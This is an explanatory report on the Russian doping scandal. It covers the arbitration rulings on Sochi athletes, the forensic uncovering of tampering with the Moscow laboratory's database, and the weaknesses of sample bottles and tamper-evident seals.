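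Judging each athlete separately can miss evidence that is visible only across many cases. Multiple T marks were concentrated among protected athletes and in bottles with too much salt, which makes ordinary wear a less likely explanation for the marks in Legkov's caps. The panel did not mention either pattern when it weighed those marks.

In 2020 a different panel stated the rule more clearly. It said that strands of evidence too weak to prove a violation separately may prove one together, but that each strand must itself "be established". This is sensible if it means that the marks must really be in the cap. But if it means that the marks alone must prove that someone opened the bottle, it rules out the weak evidence that the panel said could be combined.

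### How far did the arbitrators believe Rodchenkov?

The 2018 panel would not convict anyone on Rodchenkov's word alone, though it did not call him a liar. Much of what he said about individual athletes was hearsay. For example, he said Rodionova had told him in autumn 2013 that Legkov was taking the Duchess cocktail and responding well. The panel noted that even if she did say so, this was no evidence of what Legkov did in February.

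His claim to have swapped Legkov's urine on 23 February was different because he was describing his own actions. The panel called it a "bare assertion" because his diary for that date did not mention it. But the diary did not mention swapping Zubkov's urine that day either, and the salt showed that this swap had taken place. The omission is therefore weak evidence against his claim, especially if he left out sensitive details on purpose, as he says.

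Rodchenkov made the same claim about Zubkov's and Legkov's samples, so the abnormal salt in Zubkov's bottle gives some reason to believe him about Legkov too. How much reason depends on when he made the claim, because he could have fitted his memory to the results if he already knew which samples had abnormal salt.

In Zubkov's case, the Court of Arbitration for Sport treated Rodchenkov's testimony as support for a conclusion it had already reached from the salt evidence. This was cautious, because Rodchenkov had helped run the scheme and admitted to writing false entries in his diary. The drawback is that his testimony counted for most in cases where the other evidence was already strongest.

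By the time of the biathletes' appeals, Rodionova had contradicted him in a written statement, saying that at Sochi she had no phone that could receive pictures and no contact with the national team. Two officials from the doping control stations said that phones and other recording devices were banned there. All three had an interest in denying the scheme, and the ban may not have been enforced, but the IOC produced no picture or message to contradict them.

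Zaytseva also used blood test results to dispute one of Rodchenkov's claims. She said he had accused the whole biathlon team of having extremely high haemoglobin, a possible sign of blood doping, at a training camp in April 2013. According to her expert, blood samples taken from her between February and July that year were normal. If so, Rodchenkov was wrong about at least one member of the team, although normal blood values would not rule out steroid use.

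Her lawyers went further and claimed that someone had forged his statements. They said several experts had confirmed that the signatures had been inserted mechanically. The IOC then produced an officially certified original of his statement, and the panel dismissed the allegation as "wholly unfounded", which settled that the statements were his but left open whether they were true.

### The biathletes' appeals in 2020

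Zaytseva and her relay teammates Olga Vilukhina and Yana Romanova had agreed with the IOC to suspend their appeals until the first awards came out. A new panel heard the three cases together in March 2020 and decided them that September. It cleared Vilukhina and Romanova but found that Zaytseva had committed a violation.

The delay gave Champod time to improve his study. He had now examined many more bottles, opened bottles closed to the full 15 clicks, and worked on upright bottles with liquid in them. The Court of Arbitration for Sport held that he had answered the earlier panel's doubts, and found him "a little more persuasive" than Geoffrey Arnold, the athletes' expert. It rejected Arnold's innocent explanations, partly because the blind bottles did not show such marks. The absence of marks on those bottles does not rule out damage on the journey to London, unless they had made the same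 journey.

The panel accepted that someone had probably opened, or tried to open, two of Zaytseva's three bottles. But it said it would be reluctant to conclude from the marks alone that someone had swapped a sample, or to blame the athlete for a swap without evidence that she knew about it. Her bottle from 12 February, much like Legkov's, had multiple T marks but no abnormal salt, and the panel did not find that anyone had swapped its contents. Legkov would therefore probably have won his case even with the improved study.

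The case against Zaytseva rested on her sample of 19 February. Its sodium level was unusually high, though not physically impossible like the level in Zubkov's. The panel considered and rejected the possible causes. Zaytseva said that she was fond of salt and sometimes ate it by the spoonful, but also that she had eaten a normal breakfast and lunch that day. Her leg of the relay had lasted about 16 and a half minutes, which the panel thought too short to dehydrate a well-prepared athlete, and she had drunk as soon as possible afterwards. Her potassium had not risen with her sodium.

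From this the panel concluded that there was "no natural explanation". As in Zubkov's case, it then inferred from the added salt that the urine had been replaced, and from her DNA that she had cooperated. The finding that salt was added is much less secure here, because her reading was possible and every unusual cause had to be excluded, whereas Zubkov's reading was impossible. The panel's wording reflects this difference, since it was comfortably satisfied only that the salt was "likely" to be the result of manipulation, not that it was.

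The decision is easier to defend if the marks and the salt are considered together, since the same bottle had both. The panel instead described the salt by itself as reliable evidence of a swap.

By then, the IOC had also withdrawn its allegation about the mixed DNA in Zaytseva's sample from October 2014 and apologised to her. The 2017 commission had cited that sample as a sign of systematic doping and treated it as consistent with the other evidence. This shows how easily an innocent finding can look incriminating to a tribunal that already believes the rest of the case.

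The new panel called the life ban "evidently and grossly disproportionate" and reduced it to one Games. It also disqualified the women's relay team, which had won silver. Under the IOC's rules, one member's violation is enough to disqualify a team, so Vilukhina and Romanova lost their relay medals even though the court had cleared them.

### Breach, alteration and responsibility

The awards separate three questions that the Oswald commission had largely treated as one: whether anyone had broken into the sample store, whether anyone had altered a particular sample, and whether the athlete was responsible.

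| Question | Legkov, 2018 | Zubkov, 2018 | Zaytseva, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a swapping scheme operate at Sochi? | No ruling, but "significant evidence" that it did | No ruling, but "significant evidence" that it did | "No doubts" that it did |
| Did someone swap this sample? | Not proved | Yes, from impossible salt | Likely, from unusual salt |
| Was the athlete responsible? | Not proved | Yes, from his own urine in the swapped sample | Yes, from her own urine in the swapped sample |

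The 2018 panel declined to answer the first question because it did not need to. It ruled for Legkov because the IOC had failed to prove its case against him. It did not find that the Sochi laboratory was honest or that his bottles were intact.

A pattern across many bottles can show that someone breached the archive, but not which samples are still sound. To prove that someone altered a particular sample, an investigator needs a trace in that sample, such as the salt in Zubkov's. Proving that the athlete was responsible requires a further link to the athlete. The Sochi scheme provided that link because the replacement urine had to be the athlete's own. If the swappers had been able to use anyone's urine, the salt would have shown only that somebody had tampered with Zubkov's bottle.

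Swapping a sample also destroys the evidence that could show whether the athlete doped. If officials replaced Legkov's urine, the original is gone and retesting cannot prove that he doped. Even if the stored urine is genuine and clean, it cannot fully clear him, because swapped urine would be clean too. Under the anti-doping rules the accuser has to prove the case, so at Sochi this uncertainty mainly hurt the IOC and the athletes who had finished behind the Russians. It also deprived any innocent Russian athlete who kept his medal of the best means of showing that he deserved it.

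## What happened to the Moscow laboratory's stored samples and data?

The Moscow laboratory stored urine samples and kept a database of test results, which may survive after the urine itself is gone. WADA wanted both because they could identify athletes whose positive tests the laboratory had reported as negative. The laboratory destroyed many of the samples in 2014, and someone altered the database before WADA could copy it in January 2019.

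### The samples of 2014

In December 2014, the laboratory destroyed many of its stored samples before a WADA team arrived to collect them. According to accounts of the Independent Commission's findings, Rodchenkov ordered the destruction of 1,417 samples. Nobody can now determine how many of them contained drugs, but inspectors could at least see that samples were missing. In November 2015, WADA suspended the laboratory's accreditation on the commission's advice.

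WADA's team removed 4,144 samples on 17 December 2014, according to the Sports Integrity Initiative's *Moscow LIMS manipulation* (2019), an account of WADA's later investigation. McLaren ordered forensic tests on 37 samples from that autumn. His British expert reported marks in the caps of seized samples, which suggest that someone had swapped the urine before WADA collected it, although the expert's counts may be too high.

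McLaren's *WADA investigation of Sochi allegations* cites DNA and salt tests and concludes that sample swapping became a regular monthly practice in Moscow after the Games. Messages later deleted from the laboratory's database are further evidence of swapping in late 2014.

### How WADA obtained the database

The laboratory recorded its samples and results in a laboratory information management system, or LIMS. Its instruments also produced raw data files, which staff turned into PDF reports. Hiding a positive result completely therefore required changing or removing it in several places.

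In June 2016, Russia's Investigative Committee, a federal police agency whose chairman the president appoints, sealed the laboratory as part of a criminal investigation into the doping allegations. That year, McLaren asked for data from the laboratory's server but did not get it.

WADA first saw the database in October 2017, when a whistleblower supplied an extract covering January 2012 to August 2015. According to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020), the extract included many presumptive findings (suspicious screening results not yet confirmed) that the laboratory had neither reported nor followed up. Such results would be expected if McLaren was right about the false reporting. But a presumptive finding does not prove doping, so WADA also needed the raw data and any remaining urine.

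Russian officials answered in November 2017 that they could not release the samples because they might be evidence in the criminal case. The deadlock lasted until September 2018, when WADA reinstated RUSADA, the Russian anti-doping agency it had declared non-compliant with its rules in 2015. In return, RUSADA and the sports ministry had to obtain an authentic copy of the laboratory's data for WADA by 31 December 2018.

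A WADA team travelled to Moscow on 17 December but could not agree with its hosts on the conditions of access. It returned on 10 January 2019 and copied more than 23 terabytes of data over the following week. In April, the Russian authorities sent WADA 2,262 stored samples.

The early reinstatement was controversial. The Sports Integrity Initiative pointed out that it ended supervision of the Moscow laboratory by Britain's anti-doping agency, and that the alterations began soon afterwards. WADA argued that getting the samples and data was more important, and without the deal it might have received neither. But the deal gave whoever controlled the laboratory more than three months' notice of what WADA wanted and when.

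### What changed before and during the copying

Most of the changes that the Court of Arbitration for Sport listed were made in the month before WADA finished copying the laboratory's data. RUSADA accepted that Evgeny Mochalov, the laboratory's system administrator, had carried out the activities WADA's experts identified, but denied that they were improper.

| Date | Action on the laboratory's computers |
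|---|---|
| 17 December 2018 | Set the LIMS clock back to November 2015, and later to August 2015; deleted at least 450 database backups from 2016; overwrote the free space on the main disk with zeros; formatted a second disk; deleted the log entries for these commands |
| 1 to 9 January 2019 | Deleted 19,982 files and folders from the LIMS server, the instruments' computers and their recycle bins |
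| 8 January | Set the clock back to May 2015; replaced the database with an earlier version; deleted 632 database files; ran scripts that gave databases and files old dates, then deleted the scripts |
| 9 January | Deleted the databases for 2008 to 2011 |
| 10 January | Deleted 101 files listing instrument runs and 137 PDF reports |
| 16 January | On another server, set the clock back to August 2015, formatted one disk and overwrote the free space on another with zeros |

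A computer dates each new file by its own clock, so a file created in 2018 will be dated 2015 if someone has set the clock back to that year. Rodchenkov left the laboratory in November 2015, so WADA's investigators concluded that the false dates were meant to make the changes look like his work.

The zeros served to destroy what was left of deleted files. When a user deletes a file, the computer usually removes only the reference to it, and the contents stay on the disk until other data overwrites them. Filling the free space with zeros overwrites those contents.

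The last two entries in the table fall within WADA's visit. According to the Sports Integrity Initiative, WADA had agreed on 16 January that staff could back up one server's contents to another. The inspectors' presence therefore did not secure the machines, and the agreed backup gave staff a legitimate reason to work on them.

### How the investigators found the changes

WADA's investigators, working with digital forensics experts from the University of Lausanne, first reconstructed the laboratory's computer systems from more than 1.5 million files. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that this let them match the data to the instruments that had produced it and check whether anything was missing.

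They then compared the database from Moscow with the whistleblower's earlier copy. In the earlier copy, 245 samples had presumptive findings or confirmation tests that were missing from the Moscow database. Another 328 samples had findings in both, but the contents differed.

The whistleblower's copy contained 55 presumptive findings from a 2012 series of washout tests, which tracked steroids leaving athletes' bodies. McLaren had published 38 of them in the evidence accompanying his second report. All 38 were missing from the Moscow database, while the 17 he had not published were still there.

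If a fault had erased 38 of the 55 findings at random, the chance that it would have erased exactly the published ones is about 1 in 70 trillion. WADA's investigators suggested that someone had used McLaren's list of sample numbers to choose what to delete.

But the comparison alone does not show which copy was altered. If an ally of Rodchenkov had added 38 false findings to the whistleblower's copy and given McLaren the same 38, the pattern would look identical. The investigators therefore needed evidence from the Moscow disks, which had stayed in Russia.

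The investigators recovered some of the deleted data by carving, a technique that searches a disk's unused space for the contents of deleted files. For example, the whistleblower's copy of the database recorded presumptive findings for a male and a female biathlete, one for a trace of the steroid oxandrolone and the other for ostarine, another muscle-building drug. The Moscow database listed both samples but neither finding, and the PDF reports on those drugs were missing. The investigators recovered both PDFs, which had traces of edits that made the results look negative, and a raw data file that supported the missing findings.

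A user called "Quantum" deleted the raw data for both samples on 21 July 2016, the day the Investigative Committee inspected the laboratory. In August 2018 the International Biathlon Union told the woman that it was investigating her sample, and about four weeks later "Quantum" searched the database for that sample. The dates suggest that someone was following the case, but they do not show who.

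The investigators also recovered two Moscow backups of the database, from 6 and 9 January 2019, and found that someone had changed the records of three athletes between those dates. The changes lowered an athletics competitor's recorded ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone, a related natural hormone. A high ratio can indicate that an athlete has taken testosterone. They also removed a skater's finding for furosemide, a banned drug that increases urine output, and the confirmation of a curler's testosterone result. These differences between the backups are stronger evidence than the comparison with the whistleblower's copy, because both backups came from the laboratory.

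Mochalov left another trace when he tried to restore the server's correct date on 8 January. He entered the day and month in the wrong order, so the clock briefly jumped forward to 1 August 2019.

### The planted messages

LIMS also had an internal message forum for staff. In August 2019, Russia's sports minister, Pavel Kolobkov, sent WADA a letter in which Russian experts pointed to messages between Rodchenkov and his colleague Timofey Sobolevsky. The messages appeared to show the two men making athletes' samples look positive and taking money to cover up the results. If genuine, they would support the Russian argument that Rodchenkov had run a private extortion scheme, and that McLaren had mistaken it for a state cover-up.

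The investigators compared the forum messages in the two databases and found three with different contents, ten that existed only in the Moscow database, and 25 that existed only in the whistleblower's copy. According to the Associated Press, the investigators concluded that someone had searched through 11,227 messages to find and delete those 25.

The clearest example is message 309. In the whistleblower's copy, Evgeny Kudryavtsev, who ran the reception section, writes to Sobolevsky on 2 July 2013 that he will soon be handing something over. In the Moscow database the same message runs from Sobolevsky to Rodchenkov, is ten minutes later and much longer, and says that "we are creating the appearance of dirty samples". According to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, the Moscow disks provided four signs that someone had altered the three messages, none of which depended on the whistleblower's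 copy:

1. **Numbering.** The forum numbered messages in the order in which staff sent them. Sorted by date and time, the numbers in the Moscow database were out of sequence around the altered messages, and nowhere else.
2. **A separate log.** The database also recorded users' entries in a log. Someone had deleted the log entries for forum messages, but the investigators recovered the relevant ones from unused disk space, with the original wording.
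3. **Split storage.** A longer text may not fit in the space a short message occupied, in which case the database stores the rest elsewhere. The investigators found messages split in this way only where someone had replaced a short text with a longer one.
4. **Order of writing.** The sequence in which the database had written and deleted entries dated the edits to between 25 November 2018 and 10 January 2019.

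The dates ruled out the two men the messages incriminated. The last recorded remote connection to the laboratory's systems was in June 2016, and RUSADA never suggested that anyone unauthorised was in the building during the weeks in question.

The 25 deleted messages mattered mostly because of what they showed about Kudryavtsev. Rodchenkov had accused him of carrying bottles to the swapping room at Sochi, and Russian athletes had relied on him as a witness against Rodchenkov. In one message from October 2014, he asked a colleague to have someone write a time in November 2013 on a chain of custody form. He also asked her to pour out about 15 "pre-departure" samples, which athletes gave before travelling so that the laboratory could check them for drugs. WADA's investigators said that other deleted messages showed that he took part in swapping samples shortly before WADA's visit in December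 2014.

The evidence for the ten added and 25 deleted messages is less direct because it depends more on the whistleblower's copy. The arbitrators accepted that copy partly because it matched the recovered originals of the three altered messages. A forger could in theory have left those three alone and invented others, but he would have had to do so before October 2017, more than a year before someone in Moscow altered the three messages to help the Russian side.

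### The Russian explanations

Mochalov said in a written statement that he had only been keeping the system running. He said a predecessor had told him to set the clock back to a random date in 2015 if LIMS became unstable. He also said he had deleted log entries so that nobody would confuse his actions with system errors, and had removed unnecessary files in January as routine maintenance.

He never answered questions about this statement. On the eve of the hearing in November 2020, RUSADA told the arbitrators that he had severe pneumonia, and they gave his statement very little weight. The details he gave conflicted with other evidence, though his absence is not evidence that he lied.

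Kaspersky, a cybersecurity company whose analysis RUSADA's side had submitted, found no sign that the LIMS databases had been unstable in those weeks. The investigators found no similar deletions at the start of earlier years. Russian experts had also said that Mochalov deleted the 450 backups to free up space, but 93 per cent of the disk was already free.

Routine maintenance could explain some of what he described, since administrators do delete old files, restore backups and make mistakes with dates, but it cannot explain how an ordinary message was changed to read as a confession. The laboratory also knew that investigators were coming for an authentic copy, and it told them about none of this beforehand.

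In October 2019, the ministry gave WADA another hard drive, which it said held backups from Mochalov's computer and a virtual server. These backups included the planted messages. The investigators concluded that someone had fabricated the backups, in some cases only days before the ministry handed them over. RUSADA did not answer this conclusion in any detail and did not use the drive in its defence.

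### The ruling and RUSADA's objections

The Court of Arbitration for Sport ruled on 17 December 2020 that RUSADA had failed to procure authentic data and was therefore non-compliant with WADA's code. The arbitrators called the planting of messages "breathtaking in its audacity". WADA needed to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities, but the arbitrators said the evidence also met the stricter standard of Swiss law.

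For two years, Russia could not fly its flag or have its anthem played at the Olympics, Paralympics or world championships, and it lost the right to host or bid for these events. Its athletes could compete as neutrals. Their uniforms could carry the national colours and the word "Russia" if "Neutral Athlete" or an equivalent was at least as prominent. The arbitrators also restricted government officials' attendance. RUSADA had to pay a fine of up to $100,000 and, according to WADA (2021), $1.27 million towards the cost of the investigation.

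WADA had asked for four years of sanctions. It also wanted Russian athletes to show, before they could compete, that the data manipulation did not implicate them. The arbitrators rejected this requirement because an athlete might have to search 23 terabytes of data for a mention of his own name. Someone else had damaged these records, so an innocent athlete might have been unable to prove anything from them.

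RUSADA objected that it had never had access to the data and, in its comments on the award, that it was being punished for failing to meet an obligation it could not fulfil. WADA did not accuse it of making the changes, and the arbitrators found that the Investigative Committee controlled the laboratory when they were made. But the arbitrators held that a national agency was responsible even when its government caused the failure, since otherwise any government could damage evidence without consequences for its country's sport. The ruling is hard on RUSADA, whose director general had written in 2019 that "we were betrayed", and it makes more sense as pressure on the Russian state than as a judgement on the agency's conduct.

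RUSADA also rejected the finding of manipulation. It said that WADA had given the laboratory's staff no instructions on preparing for the copying, so they had kept using a live database, creating and deleting files every day. Clearer instructions or an immediate copy of the disks would have prevented some of the argument, but the lack of them does not explain the false dates or the altered messages.

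RUSADA's complaint about the whistleblower's copy has more substance. WADA withheld two of the underlying files and the custody documents, citing a promise of confidentiality. RUSADA could not establish who had made the copy or whether anyone had edited it. It noted that Sobolevsky and another former employee had connected to LIMS from the United States more than 350 times before June 2016. It also cited Kaspersky's finding of no trace of the copy on the laboratory's servers.

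The missing trace is weak evidence of forgery, because someone could have exported the data and assembled the copy on another computer. The copy's unknown history is a weakness, but the arbitrators found RUSADA non-compliant without relying on the copy. RUSADA's forensic expert was asked how messages in the copy could match deleted data on the Moscow disks unless they were genuine. He suggested that the whistleblower might have put them there. He had no other explanation, and nobody had produced evidence that the whistleblower had done so.

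RUSADA also objected that WADA's experts had found no manipulation of the raw data, which the instruments generate automatically, and had not compared the two databases with the samples. Testing the samples could have helped show which database was right about a particular athlete. But intact raw data in some files is not evidence about deleted files, and the investigators had found at least 337 of those.

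RUSADA also said it had only a fraction of the ten months WADA had spent on the investigation. This may have made it harder for RUSADA to challenge technical details, though its experts had access to the data on the three altered messages. RUSADA (2021) announced that it disagreed with the findings but would not appeal.

The ruling did not depend on the earlier copy, but the copy alerted WADA to the unreported findings and led it to demand the full database. Investigators then used the copy to decide where to look, and it preserved entries that they might never have recovered from the disks. It was most convincing where it matched deleted data from Moscow, because opposing sides had held the two sets of data. But when a copy comes from an anonymous source, critics can claim that the source edited it. If the laboratory had lodged a cryptographic hash with an outside body in 2015, anyone could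 have checked the copy without learning who supplied it.

### What the surviving evidence made possible

WADA's investigators identified 298 athletes whose samples looked suspicious, and concluded that the deletions and changes had materially harmed the cases against 145 of them. The arbitrators said no one could ever know how many athletes or officials had escaped detection.

The remaining records still supported many cases. The Athletics Integrity Unit's *Howman LIMS Cases a Milestone for Integrity in Sport* describes the athletics cases as built on forensic data and whistleblower testimony. A record of the original test can be evidence even when the urine is gone, if other evidence confirms the record is genuine. Russia also handed over 2,262 samples, so WADA could have urine retested where it still existed.

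By 30 April 2026, WADA's Operation LIMS had led to 302 sanctions against 291 athletes in 22 sports, with four cases still awaiting a final decision, according to The Star's *Doping-Russian doping investigation hits milestone with over 300 sanctions, says WADA* (2026). Eleven athletes had received two sanctions each. Weightlifting accounted for 107 cases and athletics for 93. RUSADA was still non-compliant because it had not met all the reinstatement conditions the court set in 2020, according to SwimSwam's *Seven Russian Aquatic Athletes Among More than 300 Sanctioned*.

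These totals do not show how much of the doping WADA uncovered. In 2023, WADA reported 203 sanctioned athletes, 73 others facing charges and 182 cases under investigation, or about 458 in all. If each case involved one athlete and no new ones opened, roughly 160 ended without a sanction. Some of those athletes may have been innocent, and in other cases the evidence may have been too damaged to use.

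## Can a better seal solve the problem?

Berlinger released a new BEREG-KIT in 2016, the year McLaren reported that the FSB could open the old one. The Rio Olympics used the new kit that summer, and after McLaren's second report the company pointed to its improved security. In September 2017 Berlinger introduced another model, the BEREG-KIT Geneva. Five months later WADA was advising the IOC not to use it, because some of the bottles could be opened by hand.

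### The bottle that opened by hand

On 19 January 2018, the anti-doping laboratory in Cologne warned WADA that people might be able to open Geneva bottles by hand after freezing. *Investigation into new Berlinger sample material* (2018), a notice from the German anti-doping agency (NADA), calls the faults isolated problems with the closure. Berlinger repeated Cologne's test and, according to WADA (2018), replied on 27 January that it could not reproduce the fault when it followed its own instructions for handling the bottles.

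Two days later the German broadcaster ARD showed a documentary in which experts opened and resealed both the Geneva bottle and the 2016 model. Sports Integrity Initiative (2018) reported that the Cologne laboratory had raised the alarm because of ARD's investigation. The experts did not need to freeze the Geneva bottles to open them, and they could open some repeatedly. The 2016 model took much more work, but they managed to put the original numbered cap on a substitute bottle. Specialists at a WADA-accredited laboratory could not tell the substitute from a genuine bottle.

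By 1 February other laboratories and testing agencies had confirmed the Geneva fault. WADA (2018) announced that people could open a proportion of the bottles by hand without leaving evidence, "whether they have been frozen or not". It advised the IOC to use the 2016 model at the PyeongChang Winter Games, which opened eight days later, and found enough kits for all the tests there. WADA said the 2016 model had "reported no such issues", which was true of opening by hand, but ARD had just shown another way to defeat it. The 2016 model was still the safer choice because defeating it took specialist work.

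WADA told agencies that had only Geneva bottles to keep using them until they could get others, and gave laboratories extra checks to make when samples arrived. USADA (2018), the American anti-doping agency, had started using the Geneva bottle in late December and kept it for the time being. It also relied on the tamper-evident tape it had wrapped around its sample boxes since 2016. Tape can reveal tampering in transit, but it gives no protection once the laboratory has unpacked the box, and the swapping at Sochi began after the boxes were unpacked.

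The Geneva fault was in one respect worse than the weakness at Sochi. The people who swapped the Sochi samples left marks in at least some of the caps, but a bottle that opens by hand may show no sign of tampering. The fault also matters for as long as the samples are stored. If an agency sealed urine in a Geneva bottle in January 2018 and keeps it for ten years, a laboratory could retest it until January 2028, and the athlete's lawyer could then cite the bottle's fault. Michael Lehner, a German sports lawyer, said in the documentary that the fight for clean sport was over. He was exaggerating, because custody records and tests of the urine would still have some value as evidence, but the seal would add little to them.

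Sports Integrity Initiative also suggested that WADA might have misunderstood how the FSB opened the Sochi bottles, since ARD's method left no marks on the cap. The 36 bottles with multiple T marks, and the excess salt in some of them, are good evidence that someone used tools on those caps. But the swappers may have had a second method that left no marks, which is another reason not to rely heavily on an unmarked cap as evidence that a bottle wasn't opened.

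### A market with few alternatives

On 2 March 2018 Berlinger told WADA that a customer had found bottles cracked after freezing. Most were Geneva bottles, which the company had already stopped making, but a few came from the latest batch of the ordinary BEREG-KIT. WADA asked selected laboratories and agencies and heard of no similar cases (WADA, 2018). Berlinger nevertheless withdrew from the anti-doping business with immediate effect that month, and WADA began looking for other suppliers.

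The withdrawal did not last. In July 2018 the company agreed to continue production and give the profits to a foundation named after Arne Ljungqvist, a former vice-president of WADA. In early 2019 it announced that it would keep making and selling the bottles itself. Its chair said an "overwhelming majority" of national anti-doping agencies had asked it to continue. The Sports Integrity Initiative questioned whether Berlinger had ever meant to leave, given the July agreement. The company also acknowledged prolonged shortages of its products during 2018.

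Those shortages may help explain why Geneva bottles stayed in use so long. In December 2018, nearly 11 months after WADA's warning, the Norwegian pole vaulter Sondre Guttormsen opened three of them after a doping test. His father filmed him and sent the video to a newspaper.

Berlinger estimated that kits for the 300,000 or more samples taken in sport each year were worth $7 million to $9 million, or at most about $23 to $30 per sample. That market is small for a product that must withstand tampering by a security service, so new manufacturers have little reason to enter it.

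Berlinger still makes the BEREG-KIT. In 2023 it announced clearer markings and a barcode on top of the cap, to make the bottles easier for laboratories to handle. The barcode helps staff find the right bottle but does not show whether anyone has opened it.

### Who tests the bottles?

In 2018 WADA's testing standard set four minimum requirements for collection equipment. Every container had to carry a unique number, the sealing system had to be tamper-evident, nothing on the equipment could identify the athlete, and everything had to be clean and sealed before use. They did not specify how much skill or time it should take to defeat the seal, or how closely an inspector would have to look to detect tampering.

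WADA said at the time that manufacturers were responsible for developing, testing and monitoring their own equipment, and that each anti-doping organisation decided which to buy. Berlinger's failure to reproduce the Geneva fault shows why manufacturers' own tests were not enough. Berlinger followed the instructions for use in its tests, but athletes close bottles in a hurry and attackers ignore the instructions.

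WADA has revised its standard since then, but the December 2025 definition of tamper-evident equipment leaves open who should check for tampering and with what instruments.

The next World Anti-Doping Code and its standards take effect on 1 January 2027, according to UK Anti-Doping's *Changes to blood sample collection waiting times from 1 April 2026*. One change concerns dried blood spots, which are small blood samples dried on absorbent material. WADA (2025) introduced requirements for the collection devices from January 2026 and promised a fuller list in the 2027 standard. During the consultation on that standard, WADA also proposed more training for chaperones and blood collection officers. Neither measure would lead anyone to examine the cap of a urine bottle already in storage.

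### What happens when researchers attack seals

Berlinger's difficulties were not unusual. Roger Johnston, an American physicist, spent many years running a team that tried to defeat seals to improve them, first at Los Alamos National Laboratory and from 2007 at Argonne. He defines defeating a seal as removing it and then putting back either the original or a counterfeit without anyone noticing. Cutting it off does not count, because the next inspector will see that it is missing.

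Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals*, reports that the Los Alamos team studied 244 kinds of seal in detail and defeated them all with tools and methods available to almost anyone. The fastest attack on each seal took one practised person 1.4 minutes on average, and half the seals lasted 43 seconds or less. Devising a successful attack took a median of 12 minutes, although learning to carry it out well often took much longer. Half of the seals were for critical uses, including 46 in use to safeguard nuclear material (Johnston 2006, *Tamper-Indicating Seals*).

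Price was a poor guide to security. The most expensive seals cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, but the correlation between price and the time needed to defeat a seal was only 0.10, where 1 would be a perfect relation. On average, a seal costing $100 more took about 30 seconds longer to defeat. Johnston's explanation is that electronic seals have more parts to attack, and that inspectors tend to believe the electronic reader even when the seal is visibly damaged. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) had already reached the same conclusion about cost from 198 seals.

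How far to trust the claim that every seal failed depends on how the team decided that an attack had succeeded. It developed 393 attacks on the 244 seals:

| Evidence that the attack worked | Share of attacks |
|---|---|
| Real users or inspectors missed it in rigorous blind or double-blind tests | 7% |
| They missed it in less formal tests | 7% |
| They saw a demonstration and agreed that it would work | 22% |
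| They heard a description and were convinced | 30% |
| The team relied on its own judgement | 34% |

Only about 28 attacks therefore passed a rigorous test. The users' agreement is some evidence, since few people want to hear that their seal is useless, but it does not show how often an inspector would miss the attack in ordinary work. Johnston did test other specialists on tampered food and drug packaging. At a conference on seals, 72 tamper-detection experts tried to identify the products that one of his students had opened, and did no better than chance.

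The Sochi bottle was strong compared with these seals. Champod's team spent six months learning to open it, and the FSB apparently worked on it from 2011 until February 2013. Even then, an examiner could find marks on dozens of the caps from Sochi.

### The urine kits that Argonne tested

Five years before the Sochi Games, Johnston, Michaud and Warner examined 23 commercial products for collecting, storing and mailing urine samples (*The Security of Urine Drug Testing*, 2009). They defeated the tamper-evident features of every product, taking between three seconds and three minutes for each. Two of the vials had a mechanism meant to break if anyone reopened the lid, but the researchers opened and closed both without leaving a trace.

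These results provide little direct evidence about the BEREG-KIT. The Argonne products were typically plastic vials with adhesive labels, and the researchers recommended glass as a better material. They also ran no blind tests and judged success from their own experience.

Their criticism of the rules is more relevant to Sochi. WADA's laboratory standard required staff to check whether a seal was missing or detached, but gave no guidance on how to spot one that had been opened covertly. Neither WADA nor the American authorities called for training in tamper detection. Most testing programmes treated chain of custody as paperwork, apparently without considering whether the paperwork was genuine.

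WADA also left the athlete to check the empty container for tampering. Johnston and colleagues thought this unrealistic because the athlete is untrained, under stress and limited to the naked eye. The amount of a drug needed to cause a positive test may also be too small to see. Sixteen of the 23 products had nothing to reveal tampering before use, so an enemy could incriminate an innocent person by contaminating the container beforehand, without having to defeat the seal on the finished sample.

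### Better procedures and better designs

Johnston's main recommendation was to improve how people use seals. In *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston and Garcia write that a seal is "no better than its use protocol". The protocol covers everything from buying and storing the seal to inspecting and disposing of it, as well as training the people involved. Johnston argues that a modest seal used with great care can detect tampering better than a sophisticated one used badly.

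The Los Alamos results give this some support. About 60 per cent of the attacks had a simple and inexpensive countermeasure, which more often changed how people fitted or checked the seal than the seal itself. Another 27 per cent had a feasible countermeasure that was harder or more expensive, and the remaining 13 per cent had no practical one. But Johnston and Garcia describe security managers who were alarmed by an attack, relaxed on hearing that a fix existed and then never applied it.

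Johnston also proposed an "anti-evidence" seal, which stores a secret code and erases it as soon as someone opens the container. An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of an opening until someone inspects it, which gives an attacker time to repair the damage or fit a counterfeit. With Johnston's seal, the presence of the code shows that nobody has opened the container, so an attacker would have to guess the erased code to hide an opening. If the code is four bytes long, the chance of guessing it correctly is 1 in 4.3 billion.

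The parts for the team's prototype cost less than $8, compared with $23 for a doping kit. But most such seals are electronic, and one on a urine bottle would have to survive up to ten years in a freezer. An attacker might also find a way to stop the seal from detecting the opening. Johnston (2005) recommends the idea in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, but he also says that every seal his team had studied could be defeated and that he expected this always to be true.

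The code also works only if the people who might tamper with the samples don't know it. If Rodchenkov's laboratory had held the list of codes, Blokhin's team could have reset each seal after opening the bottle.

### How nuclear inspectors check their seals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, has a problem much like the IOC's at Sochi. Its inspectors seal containers and doors, then leave them, sometimes for years, in buildings run by the people they are checking.

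The IAEA's traditional seal, in use since the 1960s, is a coin-sized copper and brass cap that closes a loop of wire. The agency's *Small device big effect* explains that the cap and its base have unique markings on their inner surfaces. Nuclear Engineering International reports that staff make these marks with scratches and solder and photograph them before the seal leaves headquarters. When inspectors return, they check the wire and the container, cut the seal off and take it to Vienna, where specialists compare the markings with the original ones. In 2021 the IAEA verified more than 17,000 seals that have no power supply, a category that includes this one.

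The markings protect against counterfeits. They would not reveal that someone had opened the original seal and closed it again, as the FSB did with the Sochi caps, because the markings would still match. To detect that, the specialists in Vienna also have to look for damage.

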